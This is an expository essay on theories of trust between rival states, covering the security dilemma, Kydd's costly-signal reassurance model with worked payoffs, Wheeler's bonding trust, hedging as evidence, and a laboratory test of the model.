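# Rationalist and relational theories of trust between rival states

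## What does it mean for one state to trust another?

In the study of international relations, trust is the expectation that another state, or its leader, will not exploit one's vulnerability. Scholars agree on little beyond that definition. Rationalist theories treat trust as a belief about what the other side wants, which rises and falls with the evidence. Relational theories hold that leaders who get to know each other in person can form a different kind of trust that does not depend on weighing evidence. The difference matters most for rivals, who have reasons to suspect each other but might both gain if they could stop.

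Haukkala, van de Wetering and Vuorelma (2018), in *Trust in International Relations*, date the first serious attempts to analyse trust between states to the 2000s. Before then, realists, who see states as competitors for power and security, took the lack of such trust for granted and used it to explain everything else.

### The security dilemma

Two people in the same country who sign a contract can take a breach of it to court, but states have no common authority above them, a condition scholars call anarchy. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that anarchy can stop states from cooperating even when all of them want to.

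Jervis takes his illustration from Rousseau. A party of hunters can trap a stag if every man stays at his post. They all prefer stag to rabbit, but a man who stays while another leaves to chase a rabbit gets nothing. Each hunter ranks the outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: everyone hunts the stag; I chase a rabbit while the others stay; we all chase rabbits; I stay while someone else chases a rabbit. For Jervis, the stag stands for mutual disarmament, and the hunter who gets nothing stands for a state that disarms while others keep their weapons. Everyone's first choice is to hunt together, but the hunt can still fail because a hunter who expects another to leave does best to leave too. If he voices his suspicion, he gives the others another reason to suspect him.

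States have problems that the hunters lack. A government that is content today may not be content in ten years, and its leaders cannot bind their successors, or even themselves. Worse, the steps a state takes to protect itself tend to make its neighbours feel less safe, so even two peaceful states may arm against each other. Bars on a householder's windows alarm only burglars, but a larger army makes other states less safe whether or not that is the intention. John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described a vicious circle in which groups with no higher unity over them gather power to escape the power of others, the others prepare for the worst, and everyone ends up with more to fear.

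A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints in part, shows this reasoning. W. G. Nicholson was considering whether Britain should extend a railway from Quetta to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build a line. He wrote that if Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built, it would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no net gain, but this was still much better than letting Russia build alone. He concluded that building was, on balance, the better choice. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentions the possibility that neither side might build. By Nicholson's own reckoning, that would have left Britain as safe as if both had built, without the expense of a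 railway.

The historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at a very similar idea at about the same time as Herz. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), he argued in 1951 that statesmen and diplomats had no prospect of overcoming the mutual suspicion that produced the condition. Theories of how rivals come to trust each other are, in effect, arguments that he was wrong.

### Types and signals

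Suspicion of a rival is sometimes justified. When Germany started building a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain objected that such a fleet could only be an offensive weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis judges the objection half correct, because the German navy was an anti-British instrument, but the British overlooked how far their own fleet held German trade and colonies hostage. A government that watches a rival arm therefore cannot tell by counting ships whether the rival is acting out of fear or to gain something.

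In game theory, a rival's type is what that state or its leader prefers. A benign type would rather return cooperation than exploit it, while a hostile type would rather exploit it. Outsiders cannot observe a type directly.

The buyer of a used car has the same difficulty, because only the seller knows whether the engine is sound. The seller's assurance that the car runs beautifully doesn't help, since the owner of a wreck would say the same. Such statements are cheap talk, which a hostile type can make as easily as a benign one, without giving up or risking anything. An offer to pay for every repair over the next two years is more informative, because the owner of a sound car risks little by it and the owner of a wreck risks a great deal. A costly signal is an act that a benign type is willing to take but a hostile type is not, because the hostile type would lose or risk more by it. This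 difference in cost makes the signal informative. A state banquet reveals very little, even though it is expensive, because it is just as expensive for a government that plans to attack its guests.

Reassurance is action meant to convince another state that one's own state is a benign type. A state might attempt it by giving a speech about its peaceful intentions, which is cheap talk, or by withdrawing troops it would need for a successful invasion, which may be a costly signal. On the rationalist account, only the withdrawal should succeed. Kydd's formal model, the most developed version of that account, works out the conditions under which reassurance succeeds.

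However, the receiver has to recognise that the signal is costly. Nicholas Wheeler emphasises this in *Trusting Enemies* (2018), the main statement of the relational view. Reviewing the book in *Roundtable XI-4* (2019), by Jervis, Stein and colleagues, Janice Gross Stein summarises his position: whether a signal looks costly depends on what is in the receiver's head, which the sender does not control.

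### Three definitions of trust

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) defines trust as a belief that the other side prefers to return cooperation rather than exploit it. A government can hold this belief about leaders it has never met and strongly dislikes, and can hold it without ever acting on it. This calculating form of trust comes in degrees because it is the probability one side assigns to the other being a benign type. How high the probability must be before a peaceful state will risk cooperation depends on what the state stands to gain and lose.

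E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* gives Aaron Hoffman's definition of trust as an actor's perception that it may "safely delegate control over its interests" to another, under certain circumstances. The other side then has discretion to help or to harm. Hoffman calls this a fiduciary approach, and Haukkala and colleagues explain that it starts from the expectation that others will do what is right. They take a related view from the philosopher Martin Hollis, that the act of trusting obliges the other side to honour that trust.

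Hoffman's definition therefore covers a government that would profit by exploiting its partner but refrains because it has accepted a duty. This case fits awkwardly with Kydd's definition, although Kydd could reply that the sense of duty is simply one of the government's preferences. If a state thinks fairly well of a rival's intentions but is unwilling to entrust anything important to the rival, Kydd can say that it trusts to a degree, whereas under Hoffman's definition it does not yet trust.

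Wheeler's bonding trust is trust between two people that no longer rests on calculating the risk of betrayal, a state of mind he calls trust as suspension. Betrayal remains possible, but each leader has come to value the other's security as well as his own. Warm relations are not enough to create this kind of trust. On Wheeler's account, George H. W. Bush left the 1989 Malta summit with a positive view of his relationship with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, but then spent months estimating whether Gorbachev could keep his word about avoiding violence in the Baltic republics. Under Kydd's definition, an estimate of that kind is trust if it is favourable enough, but Wheeler takes it as a sign that the bond had stopped short of suspension.

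Many scholars deny that anything based on calculation counts as trust. Tuomas Forsberg, who wrote the closing chapter of *Trust in International Relations*, reports this view but doesn't adopt it, because the rational approach at least provides a baseline for comparing the others. He seems right. A forecast or a bond can lead a president to take the same risk, and it is more useful to ask what would strengthen or destroy each than whether both count as trust.

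Brian Rathbun describes another kind of trust, generalized trust, which is a disposition to expect others to return cooperation, whoever they are. It requires no evidence about a particular rival or acquaintance with its leader. He argues that statesmen who have it are more eager to commit their countries to binding treaties.

This leaves open who does the trusting. Forsberg admits that it is not always clear how a state can trust anyone, except as a sum of individuals. He answers in part that officials think and act on behalf of the nation, and that bureaucracies can develop their own cultures of trust or suspicion. Kydd avoids the problem by modeling each state as a single actor. Wheeler avoids it by focusing on leaders, but must then explain how their trust spreads to anyone else.

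### Trust, punishment, shared interest and verification

Cooperation is poor evidence of trust. Forsberg notes that parties may cooperate because someone forces them to, and parties who trust each other may have no need to cooperate.

Fear of punishment is one substitute for trust. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other game that Jervis uses, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so cheating is the only rational choice in a single round. If the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, cooperation can become worthwhile, because a player who cheats now faces retaliation later. Kydd argues that this kind of cooperation does not involve trust. Each side can be certain that the other would exploit it given the chance, and still cooperate as long as the threat of retaliation holds. To distinguish this from cooperation based on trust, one would have to ask what each side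 would do if the threat disappeared.

Shared interest is different from trust too, although Kydd's definition brings them close together. The stag hunters' interests fully align, but they may all go home with rabbits if they don't believe the others will act on that common interest. Kydd defines trust as this belief. Two governments can have compatible aims for decades without either of them thinking so. Trust is also unnecessary when a shared interest leaves no temptation to cheat. Two countries that both want pirates out of a strait can rely on each other's patrols without any opinion about each other's character.

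How verification relates to trust is less clear. Inspectors who count missiles tell a government what its rival has done, so it need not take the rival's word for that. The government learns less about what the rival would do once the inspections end. But verification also gives early warning, which reduces the damage that cheating can do. Jervis argues that states that can withstand being cheated in a bargain can more easily trust others, since they need not react to the first ambiguous sign of menace. By this reasoning, controls make trust easier. But one can also argue that a government that insists on inspectors reveals its suspicion and never finds out whether it could have managed without them. Forsberg thinks that rational and psychological approaches differ mainly over whether control makes trust more or less likely.

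Jervis's argument about vulnerability implies that trust is hard to infer from behaviour. A hunter who will starve if he misses one meal is likely to go after the rabbit even if he trusts his companions a great deal, because his conduct depends on the stakes as much as on his opinion of the others.

### How could an observer tell?

Leaders' statements about trust are weak evidence of it, for a reason Forsberg calls paradoxical. Leaders most need the language of trust when they want to build it and are unsure that it exists, while people who take trust for granted have little reason to mention it. Researchers have instead looked for missing safeguards. Hoffman treats the absence of oversight mechanisms as a good indicator of trust, and in 2014 Vincent Keating and Jan Ruzicka proposed looking for the absence of hedges.

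A hedge is anything that limits the damage if a partner betrays a state's trust, such as an exit clause in a treaty, an alliance with a third country or a war plan. Hedges use up money, effort or goodwill, so a state that does not fear betrayal has little reason to keep them up. An observer can therefore look for hedges that a state dropped, or that it could have adopted but never did. Dropped hedges are better evidence, because someone decided to drop them on a particular date and may have recorded why. Hedges that were never adopted are harder to find because the researcher first has to imagine what they could have been.

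A test of this kind, applied strictly, finds little trust even where one might expect it. Stiles, in *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, studied European microstates' relations with their partners over the past few centuries and found that most of them hedge carefully, for example by agreeing only to arrangements with opt-out clauses. Rival states with large armies are unlikely to trust each other more than these microstates trust their partners.

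Forsberg objects that the absence of hedges does not prove trust, and their presence does not prove distrust. A weak state may have no means of protecting itself, while a strong one may keep a hedge out of bureaucratic habit or because of a third country. Some hedges are also secret. A government that is ninety per cent sure of a rival's good faith may still keep its nuclear deterrent if the other ten per cent means annihilation. The hedging test can detect nearly complete trust, but it may miss a rise in calculating trust from twenty per cent to sixty, even if that rise is all a negotiation achieves.

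The test also looks at states, but two leaders may trust each other while their states continue to hedge. After meeting the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un in Singapore in June 2018, Donald Trump said "I do trust him", yet both governments continued to allow for the risk of conflict in their military planning. Wheeler, replying to his critics in the exchange that Jervis and colleagues published, saw no contradiction in this. Evidence that Trump or Kim was himself still calculating would count against his theory, but he conceded that the evidence did not exist to say either way. He could not rely on the two men's public statements either, because he and Marcus Holmes allow for "fake bonding", in which a leader feigns friendship to extract concessions.

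So Wheeler needs private letters, minutes and memoirs, which usually appear long after the event. Bonding trust may be real even if nobody outside the room can confirm it at the time. This seriously limits the theory's use on leaders who are still in office.

### Which comes first, and how far does it reach?

Rationalist and relational theories agree that rivals sometimes come to trust each other, but disagree about whether the signal or the trust comes first. Kydd puts the signal first. A state does something that an exploiter would not do, and its rival then judges it more likely to be trustworthy. Wheeler holds, in a line that Keren Yarhi-Milo quotes in her review for Jervis and colleagues, that relationships of bonded trust are "causally prior to the accurate interpretation of signals"; until the bond exists, a leader may explain away even the most generous concession. The order affects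 how far we should expect trust to transfer, so that trust gained on one issue makes a state readier to take risks with the same rival on another. Forsberg gives a reason for caution, observing that NATO's European members may have trusted the United States on security without trusting it on the environment. A belief about what a rival wants should carry over only as far as the rival wants similar things on the new issue. A bond with a leader might extend to any subject that the leader controls, but be of no use once he leaves office. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, the SI Dialogue, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "AI Dialogue". Whether trust from those talks could help with nuclear or biological dangers depends on which kind of trust, if either, they produce.

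## How can a costly signal create trust?

The obvious way for a state to show that it means no harm is to give up some of its ability to do harm. But this usually weakens its defences too, so a benign state may also be reluctant to do it. Rationalists therefore have to explain why a benign state would do it anyway. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) explains this with a two-round game, which Kydd developed further in chapter 7 of his 2005 book. The central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

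In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) restated the game with small whole-number payoffs before testing it in a laboratory. A reader can work out the whole argument by hand with these numbers.

### A single round

Picture two states with armies on a common border. Each can pull its troops back (cooperate) or keep them forward (defect), and each has to choose without knowing what the other will do. What a state gets depends on both choices and on its type:

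| Outcome | Benign state | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects, the rival cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, the rival defects | −1 | −1 |

Both types of state lose the same amount if they pull back alone. They differ only in that the benign state prefers mutual restraint to exploiting its rival's restraint, and the hostile state prefers the reverse. In a single round, the hostile state always defects, as players do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the benign state wants to match its rival, as the hunters do in Jervis's Stag Hunt.

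Prior trust, t, is the probability each state assigns to its rival being benign before either has acted. Suppose benign states cooperate. A benign state that cooperates then gets 2 with probability t and −1 with probability 1 − t, for an average of 2t − (1 − t), or 3t − 1. If it defects, it gets 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise, for an average of t. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting only if 3t − 1 ≥ t, or t ≥ 1/2.

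The threshold of one half comes from these particular payoffs. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, derive the general threshold and show that a state needs more trust when it has more to gain by defecting against a cooperator, or more to lose by cooperating alone. If a benign state lost 3 instead of 1 by pulling back alone, for example, it would need t to be at least 3/4. They also point out that trust must be mutual. If Ruritania is certain that Freedonia is benign, but Freedonia thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that Ruritania is, Freedonia will keep its troops forward. Ruritania can foresee this and will do the same.

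So two benign states with t = 1/3 both stay armed on the border, and neither gives the other any reason to trust it more.

### A first step before the main one

Kydd adds an earlier round in which the states can learn something about each other. Suppose they will soon decide whether to withdraw from the whole front, but must first decide about one sector of it. The game runs as follows:

1. Each state learns its own type. Both know t, which for simplicity is the same on each side.
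2. Both choose at the same time whether to cooperate over the sector. The payoffs are those in the table multiplied by α, the first-round stakes. If α is 1/4, the sector matters a quarter as much as the whole front.
3. Each sees what the other did and revises its estimate of the other's type.
4. Both choose again, this time over the whole front and for the full payoffs, and the game ends.

Kydd looks for a separating equilibrium, in which benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile states defect. If both states cooperate, each then knows that the other is benign, and they go on to cooperate over the whole front. Each side assumes that a first-round defector is hostile and defects against it in the second round. This assumption is correct in equilibrium, since only hostile states defect, but it prevents a benign state from holding back out of caution and explaining itself afterwards.

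Acemoglu and Wolitzky call the benefit of cooperating first an "option value". A state that cooperates over the sector can still cooperate over the front if its rival proves benign, or protect itself if the rival proves hostile, whereas a state that defects over the sector can expect only mutual defection afterwards, whoever it faces. They compare this logic to Watson's earlier idea of "starting small".

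For the equilibrium to hold, neither type must gain by breaking the pattern.

A hostile state might break it by pretending to be benign. If it cooperates in the first round, it gives up exactly α, whatever its rival does: it gets α instead of 2α from a rival that cooperates, and −α instead of 0 from one that defects. In return it may fool a benign rival into withdrawing from the whole front, which is worth 2. Only a benign rival would fall for this, so the pretender can expect 2t. Pretending does not pay as long as

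α ≥ 2t.

A benign state might break the pattern by holding back. If its rival is benign, cooperating in the first round gains it α, because it gets 2α instead of α. If its rival is hostile, cooperating loses it α. When t is below 1/2, the loss is more likely than the gain, and cooperating costs on average α(1 − t) − αt, or α(1 − 2t). In return, the state gets to cooperate with a benign rival over the whole front. This is again worth 2 and again happens with probability t. So a benign state will take the first step as long as α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t, or

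α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

The first-round stakes that separate the types therefore lie in the range

**2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).**

Both types of state stand to gain 2t in the second round by cooperating in the first. Kydd's mechanism depends entirely on a difference in what they give up to do so: the hostile state loses α, while the benign state expects to lose only α(1 − 2t), because it values the mutual cooperation it may get in the first round.

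### Two worked cases

With t = 1/3, the range is 2/3 to 2. The table shows each type's expected payoff over both rounds at three levels of first-round stakes, if everyone else follows the pattern.

| First-round stakes (α) | Benign state cooperates | Benign state holds back | Hostile state pretends | Hostile state defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
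| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

At α = 1, a trustworthy state does best by cooperating and an untrustworthy one by defecting, so each state's choice reveals its type. If both cooperate, trust (t) rises from 1/3 to 1, and they can withdraw from the whole front.

At α = 1/2, the step is too small to show that a state is trustworthy. A hostile state does better by pretending to be trustworthy, because it gives up little over the sector and may win a great deal over the front. Its rival can work this out, and so has no reason to trust a state more for pulling back.

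At α = 3, a withdrawal would be convincing, because a hostile state wouldn't fake one. But the step is too large for a benign state to risk, because the chance that it would withdraw alone is two in three, and the sector matters more to it than anything it could hope to gain later.

With t = 0.1, the range runs only from 0.20 to 0.25. The first step must be much smaller than the main one, as common sense would suggest for rivals who deeply distrust each other. Such a small step can still show that a state is benign, even though a step of 1/2 was too small at t = 1/3, because a hostile state now thinks it has only a one in ten chance of meeting a benign rival that it could fool. It expects to gain only 0.2 from pretending, so even a small sacrifice is enough to deter it.

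### Why the range narrows as mistrust deepens

As t falls, both limits fall, but the upper limit falls faster. The width of the range is 4t²/(1 − 2t), which is 1.33 when t is 1/3 and 0.05 when t is 0.1. The range also shrinks relative to the size of the steps. The largest workable step is three times the smallest at t = 1/3, but only 25 per cent larger at t = 0.1 and about 2 per cent larger at t = 0.01.

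Deep mistrust makes it hard to find an act that a benign state would take and a hostile one would not. A benign state is more willing than a hostile one to take the first step only to the extent that it hopes for mutual cooperation in that round. If it thinks its rival is almost certainly hostile, it has little hope of that. It then expects to lose nearly as much by cooperating as a hostile state would, for the same reward, so the two types behave alike.

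### When the types do not separate

Outside the range, the game has other equilibria. If t is 1/2 or more, benign states would cooperate even in a single round, and no first step is too large for them. The lower limit still applies. If the first step is smaller than that, both types cooperate in the first round, so neither state learns anything about the other, and hostile states then exploit benign ones over the main issue. States can therefore end up less informed when trust is high than when it is low.

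If t is below 1/2 and the first-round stakes are above the upper limit, both types defect in both rounds. Yoder and Haynes identify this outcome with the predictions of offensive realism, which holds that states must assume the worst about one another's intentions.

If t is below 1/2 and the stakes are below the lower limit, hostile states sometimes pretend to be benign. If they all pretended, cooperation would carry no information and t would not change. No benign state would then cooperate over the main issue, so hostile states would gain nothing by pretending. Hostile states therefore cooperate in the first round only with some probability, and benign states trust that cooperation only with some probability. The signal still has a little value, but some benign states suffer large losses because they believe it.

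At every level of trust and stakes, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone defects in both rounds. If each side expects the other to defect regardless, neither can gain by cooperating alone. Kydd sets this equilibrium aside, as do Yoder and Haynes, on the grounds that states that trust each other enough are unlikely to settle for defection when both could do better. This is reasonable at t = 1/3 but less convincing at t = 0.1, where a benign state that cooperates at stakes of 0.20 can expect a total of only 0.06, compared with 0 if everyone defects. A nervous government might well pass up such a small expected gain, so even when the stakes fall within the range, reassurance is possible but not guaranteed.

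### Signals that are too cheap or too dangerous

Evan Montgomery and Sebastian Rosato doubt that states can find usable signals in practice. As Yoder and Haynes describe their objection, reassurance faces a "Goldilocks problem". When states are insecure or distrustful, a cooperative gesture is too dangerous even for a benign state. When exploitation is difficult or unlikely to succeed, hostile states can make the gesture too, so it is not evidence of benign intentions. The conditions in between rarely, if ever, occur. Rosato (2015), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, went further and argued that neither states' behaviour nor their domestic characteristics are a reliable basis for judging their intentions, so competition will remain the norm.

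Kydd was one of four scholars who responded to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2016). His 2005 book had already given a general answer to the Goldilocks problem. He wrote that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", because they can find a set of signals suited to their situation. The greater the mistrust, the smaller the first step should be. Yoder and Haynes explain why, in theory, such a step must exist. Both types lose equally if a rival exploits them, but only the hostile type also gives up a gain by cooperating, so the benign type is always more willing to cooperate.

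The formula confirms Kydd's point, since the upper limit exceeds the lower one whenever t is between 0 and 1/2. It also shows how precise the states' estimates would have to be. Suppose t is 0.10 and the states agree on a first step with stakes of 0.22, well inside the range. If t were really 0.12, hostile states would gain by faking the same step. If it were 0.08, benign states would refuse to take it. No government can measure its rival's trust to the nearest two percentage points, or tell whether a sector of the front is worth 22 or 26 per cent of the whole.

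States may also have little choice about the stakes. In the game, α is fixed, and the players decide only whether to cooperate. When Kydd writes that states can find the right signals, he assumes that they can adjust α, for instance by dividing a large concession into parts, but some concessions cannot be divided. If the only first step available matters as much as the main one, so that α is 1, the types separate only when t is between 1/4 and 1/2. States whose trust is below 1/4 cannot use that step to build more.

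In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) gives further reasons to expect reassurance to be difficult. He compares it with coercive bargaining, in which a state tries to convince its rival that it is determined to fight for something. A determined state can often find signals that would be costly only for a bluffer, but a benign state trying to reassure its rival often has only signals that leave it more vulnerable.

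Shifts in power make reassurance harder. A rising state has good reason to behave well while others can still check it, whatever it intends to do later, so its restraint today is weak evidence of how it will behave in the future. Its motives may also be unclear. A state that withdraws troops from one border may want peace with that neighbour, or may simply need them on another border. Yoder concludes that reassurance is systematically harder than signalling resolve, but does not claim it is impossible.

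Kydd's game also assumes that each side correctly sees what the other has done. Acemoglu and Wolitzky relax this assumption in a single-step game in which one state moves first and the other may mistake cooperation for defection. With the payoffs used above, and a second state that responds in kind, a benign first mover needs t to be only 1/3 if its rival never makes this mistake. Moving in turn helps because a state that defects first can no longer take its rival by surprise. If the rival misreads a third of all cooperative acts, however, the requirement rises back to 1/2, which cancels the advantage of moving in turn.

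When the two states play this game repeatedly, the outcome depends on who knows about the mistakes. If both can see that a gesture was misperceived, two benign states can keep trying and eventually convince each other. If only the receiver knows what it saw, the sender can't tell whether the receiver's next hostile act is an attack or a reply to something the sender never did. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that two benign states can then fall into permanent conflict. This is a particular danger for the small first steps that Kydd recommends to the most mistrustful rivals, because a small withdrawal is easy to miss or misread.

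Kydd is more persuasive than those who say that credible reassurance is impossible in principle. Rosato's standard of reliability also seems too strict, since a benign state in this game needs only to believe that its rival is more likely benign than not. But the narrower claim that usable signals are scarce holds up well, especially for the rivals that most need them.

### Risk and cost

Kydd's signal is arguably risky rather than costly. Someone who burns a banknote to make a point loses the money whatever happens next, but a benign state that cooperates in the first round loses only if its rival turns out to be hostile. If the rival is also benign, the state gets 2α, the best outcome available to it in that round.

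Kydd stated his central result in terms of willingness to take risks, so the objection is more to his label than his logic. Yoder also partly resolves the difficulty by requiring only that a credible signal be costly to a dishonest sender. First-round cooperation meets this requirement because a hostile state that cooperates gives up α for certain.

The distinction still matters because the expected loss from a risky signal depends on what the sender believes about the receiver. If a first step carried a fixed loss that any benign state could bear, a government's refusal to take it would be strong evidence of hostility. If the step is risky because it relies on the other side's good faith, the government may have refused out of fear. In Kydd's game, hostility and fear cannot be confused within the separating range, because both sides know t and can tell that a benign state would have accepted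 the risk. Real governments do not know how much their rivals trust them, so one that follows Kydd's rule of assuming every defector is hostile will misjudge some that are only afraid.

Making a signal more dangerous to send would deter hostile states from sending it, but it would deter benign ones too. The ideal signal would deprive a hostile state of something it wants while exposing a benign state to as little danger as possible. Yoder and Haynes mention investment in mainly defensive technologies as one candidate, because it limits what an expansionist state can do and requires a state with no wish to expand to give up much less. For example, a state that gives up its landing craft and keeps its coastal guns can no longer invade an island but can still defend its own shore.

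### Domestic policy as a signal

Domestic policy offers another way to reduce the risk. In Kydd's first round, pulling back is dangerous because its value depends on whether the rival pulls back too. When a government frees political prisoners or relaxes its control of the press, most of the consequences for that government arise at home, and a foreign rival can do little to change them. If governments that prefer such policies also tend to prefer cooperation abroad, the rival can treat these reforms as some evidence that the government wants to cooperate. Domestic reform could then give states a way to begin building trust when even a modest cut in arms looks too dangerous.

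A small change to the game shows how much difference this makes. Let β be the share of its first-round payoff that a state receives as if its rival had cooperated, whatever the rival actually does. At β = 0 this is Kydd's original game, and at β = 1 the rival's choice has no effect on the payoff. A hostile state still gives up α by pretending, so the lower limit on the stakes remains 2t. The upper limit rises, because a benign state now has less to fear from a hostile rival. It becomes

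α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t − 2β(1 − t)).

When t = 0.1 and β = 1/4, the range widens from 0.20–0.25 to 0.20–0.57. Once β reaches 1/2, the range has no upper limit at any level of trust. A benign state then does no worse by cooperating with a hostile rival than by defecting against it, so it has no reason to hold back, however important the decision is. Only half of the Goldilocks problem remains, because a step can still be too small to prove anything but can no longer be too large to risk. Rivals could then start with a dramatic change instead of a cautious one. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms inside the Soviet Union, some of which came before his main arms agreements with Washington, are the most prominent possible example.

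A government can also use domestic policy to make the first move without expecting an immediate return. After Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in May 1961, American officials were wary of him, partly because he had once had Communist ties. They held back support while his government suppressed Communists at home and pushed through economic reforms. By October the American ambassador reported that the new regime offered much hope, and Park visited the White House before the end of the year. Though illiberal, his crackdown reassured American officials because a government that fought Communists at home seemed likely to side with the United States against them abroad. But South Korea was a client that wanted American support, and a rival would be harder to win over this way.

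The argument's weak point is its link between domestic and foreign preferences. The calculation above assumes that a hostile state dislikes the reform as much as it dislikes passing up a chance to exploit its rival. If the state has no objection to the reform, it gives up nothing by carrying it out, and the rival learns nothing from it, however large the reform is. A government may free its economy because it wants peace or because it wants to pay for a bigger army. Yoder's point about unclear motives applies especially here, since most governments have many domestic reasons for their domestic policies. Rosato rejects domestic characteristics as a guide to intentions altogether. Unlike a free press, a troop withdrawal at least reduces a state's ability to attack.

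Domestic reform is therefore safer for the sender than a military concession, but harder for the receiver to interpret. It may still help even if it only partly convinces the receiver. If reform raised t from 0.1 to 0.25, two rivals would still trust each other too little to cooperate in a single round. But the range of workable first steps would widen from 0.20–0.25 to 0.50–1.00, giving them a much better chance of finding a military concession in that range.

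## Do people read costly signals as the model predicts?

Kydd's argument depends on the receiver as well as the sender. When a benign state takes a step that a hostile one would refuse, Kydd assumes that its rival will recognise what the step means, raise its estimate that the state is benign, and act on the new estimate. If real receivers often fail to do this, a benign state that foresees the failure has less reason to take the step.

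Researchers have studied how people interpret costly signals by paying participants to play Kydd's game, running survey experiments, and reading what governments wrote while judging real adversaries.

### A laboratory version of the game

Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, almost all undergraduates, to play the game for money at Purdue University. They collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions, each with 24 to 43 plays. In each play, players met a randomly chosen partner. They learned whether they themselves were benign or hostile, but knew only the chance that their partner was benign, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The first-round stakes, α, also varied at random among 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 2.

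The payoffs had the same structure as in the border example. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated, $0.67 for defecting against a cooperator, $0.33 if both defected, and nothing for cooperating alone. A hostile player earned $0.67 if both cooperated and $1 for defecting against a cooperator, with the other payoffs unchanged.

Between the rounds, players saw what their partner had done and guessed his type, earning $0.50 for a correct guess. They also stated their confidence in the guess, from 50 to 100 per cent. Yoder and Haynes could therefore check both whether cooperation was good evidence that a player was benign and whether his partner thought so.

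Yoder and Haynes deliberately designed their experiment to favor the model. Players knew the prior probability exactly, saw each other's moves without error and had no history with their partner. According to the model, benign players should have cooperated in the first round under 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and benign pairs should always have cooperated in the second round under 14 of them. A theory that works in the laboratory may still fail among governments, but if it fails even in the laboratory, it is probably not a good explanation of anything. In preliminary trials, which used only the lowest level of trust, players cooperated so much less than predicted that the researchers added the two higher levels.

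### What the model got right

Benign pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes (α) were intermediate, and much less often when α was 0.2 or 2. This pattern is Kydd's central prediction. It appeared at all three levels of prior trust, but was statistically significant only at the highest and lowest.

It also arose for the reasons Kydd gave. Benign players cooperated in the first round at much the same rate when α was 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and less often above that. Hostile players cooperated much less at 0.4 than at 0.2. The two types therefore behaved most differently in the middle of the range, where the step was already unattractive to hostile players but did not yet deter benign ones.

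Cooperation became better evidence that a player was benign as the stakes rose. Benign players sent under 60 per cent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes (α = 0.2) and nearly 85 per cent at the highest (α = 2). If the three levels of prior trust came up equally often, half of all players were benign, so a benign player was less than one and a half times as likely as a hostile one to cooperate at the lowest stakes, but more than five times as likely at the highest.

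Players' trust rose more when they saw a partner cooperate at high stakes than at low stakes, and benign players were then more likely to cooperate in the second round. The players could not talk to each other, so they could learn about their partners only from the payoffs and the moves.

Players relied on the signal even when, according to the model, they didn't need it. The model predicted that benign players with prior trust of 2/3 would cooperate in the second round whatever the first-round stakes had been, because they already trusted their partners enough. But they too cooperated most often when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

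### What the model got wrong

The players cooperated far less than predicted. Across all levels of trust, the share of benign pairs that cooperated in the second round peaked at just over 40 per cent, at α = 0.6. When prior trust was 2/3, the share peaked at 54 per cent, at α = 1, where the model predicts 100 per cent.

These figures count pairs in which both players cooperated, so one doubter is enough to rule a pair out. If two benign players each cooperate three times in four, independently of each other, both cooperate only 56 per cent of the time. The best result in the experiment therefore does not mean that half of the benign players were unwilling to cooperate. But two states trying to reassure each other also need both sides to be willing.

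Low prior trust reduced cooperation more than Kydd's conclusions suggest. When prior trust (t) was 1/3, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes between 0.4 and 1. Kydd's range narrows at low trust, but that cannot explain this result, because stakes of 0.8 and 1 are still well inside it at t = 1/3. Most benign pairs failed even though the experimenters had found a suitable first step for them.

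Much of the failure came from benign players who defected in the first round when cooperating would have earned them more. Yoder and Haynes identified the conditions in which cooperating was the better choice for a benign player, given how other participants actually behaved. In those conditions, benign players defected 43.4 per cent of the time. With prior trust of 2/3 and α = 0.6, for example, cooperating in the first round earned $0.91 on average, compared with $0.65 for defecting.

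Risk aversion may explain some of this, because a cautious player might reasonably give up some expected income to avoid being exploited. But it would not make players worse at guessing their partner's type, and those who defected guessed correctly only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. The defectors also raised their trust less after seeing a partner cooperate, by 0.189 on average compared with 0.254. Yoder and Haynes conclude that many of these players were irrationally pessimistic, and that offensive realism may describe how some people behave, although it fails as an account of how rational states must behave.

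These players raised their trust by about three quarters as much as the cooperators did. Someone who assumed the worst would not have raised it at all, so "worst-case thinking" seems too strong a description. They look more like people who demand stronger evidence before they trust.

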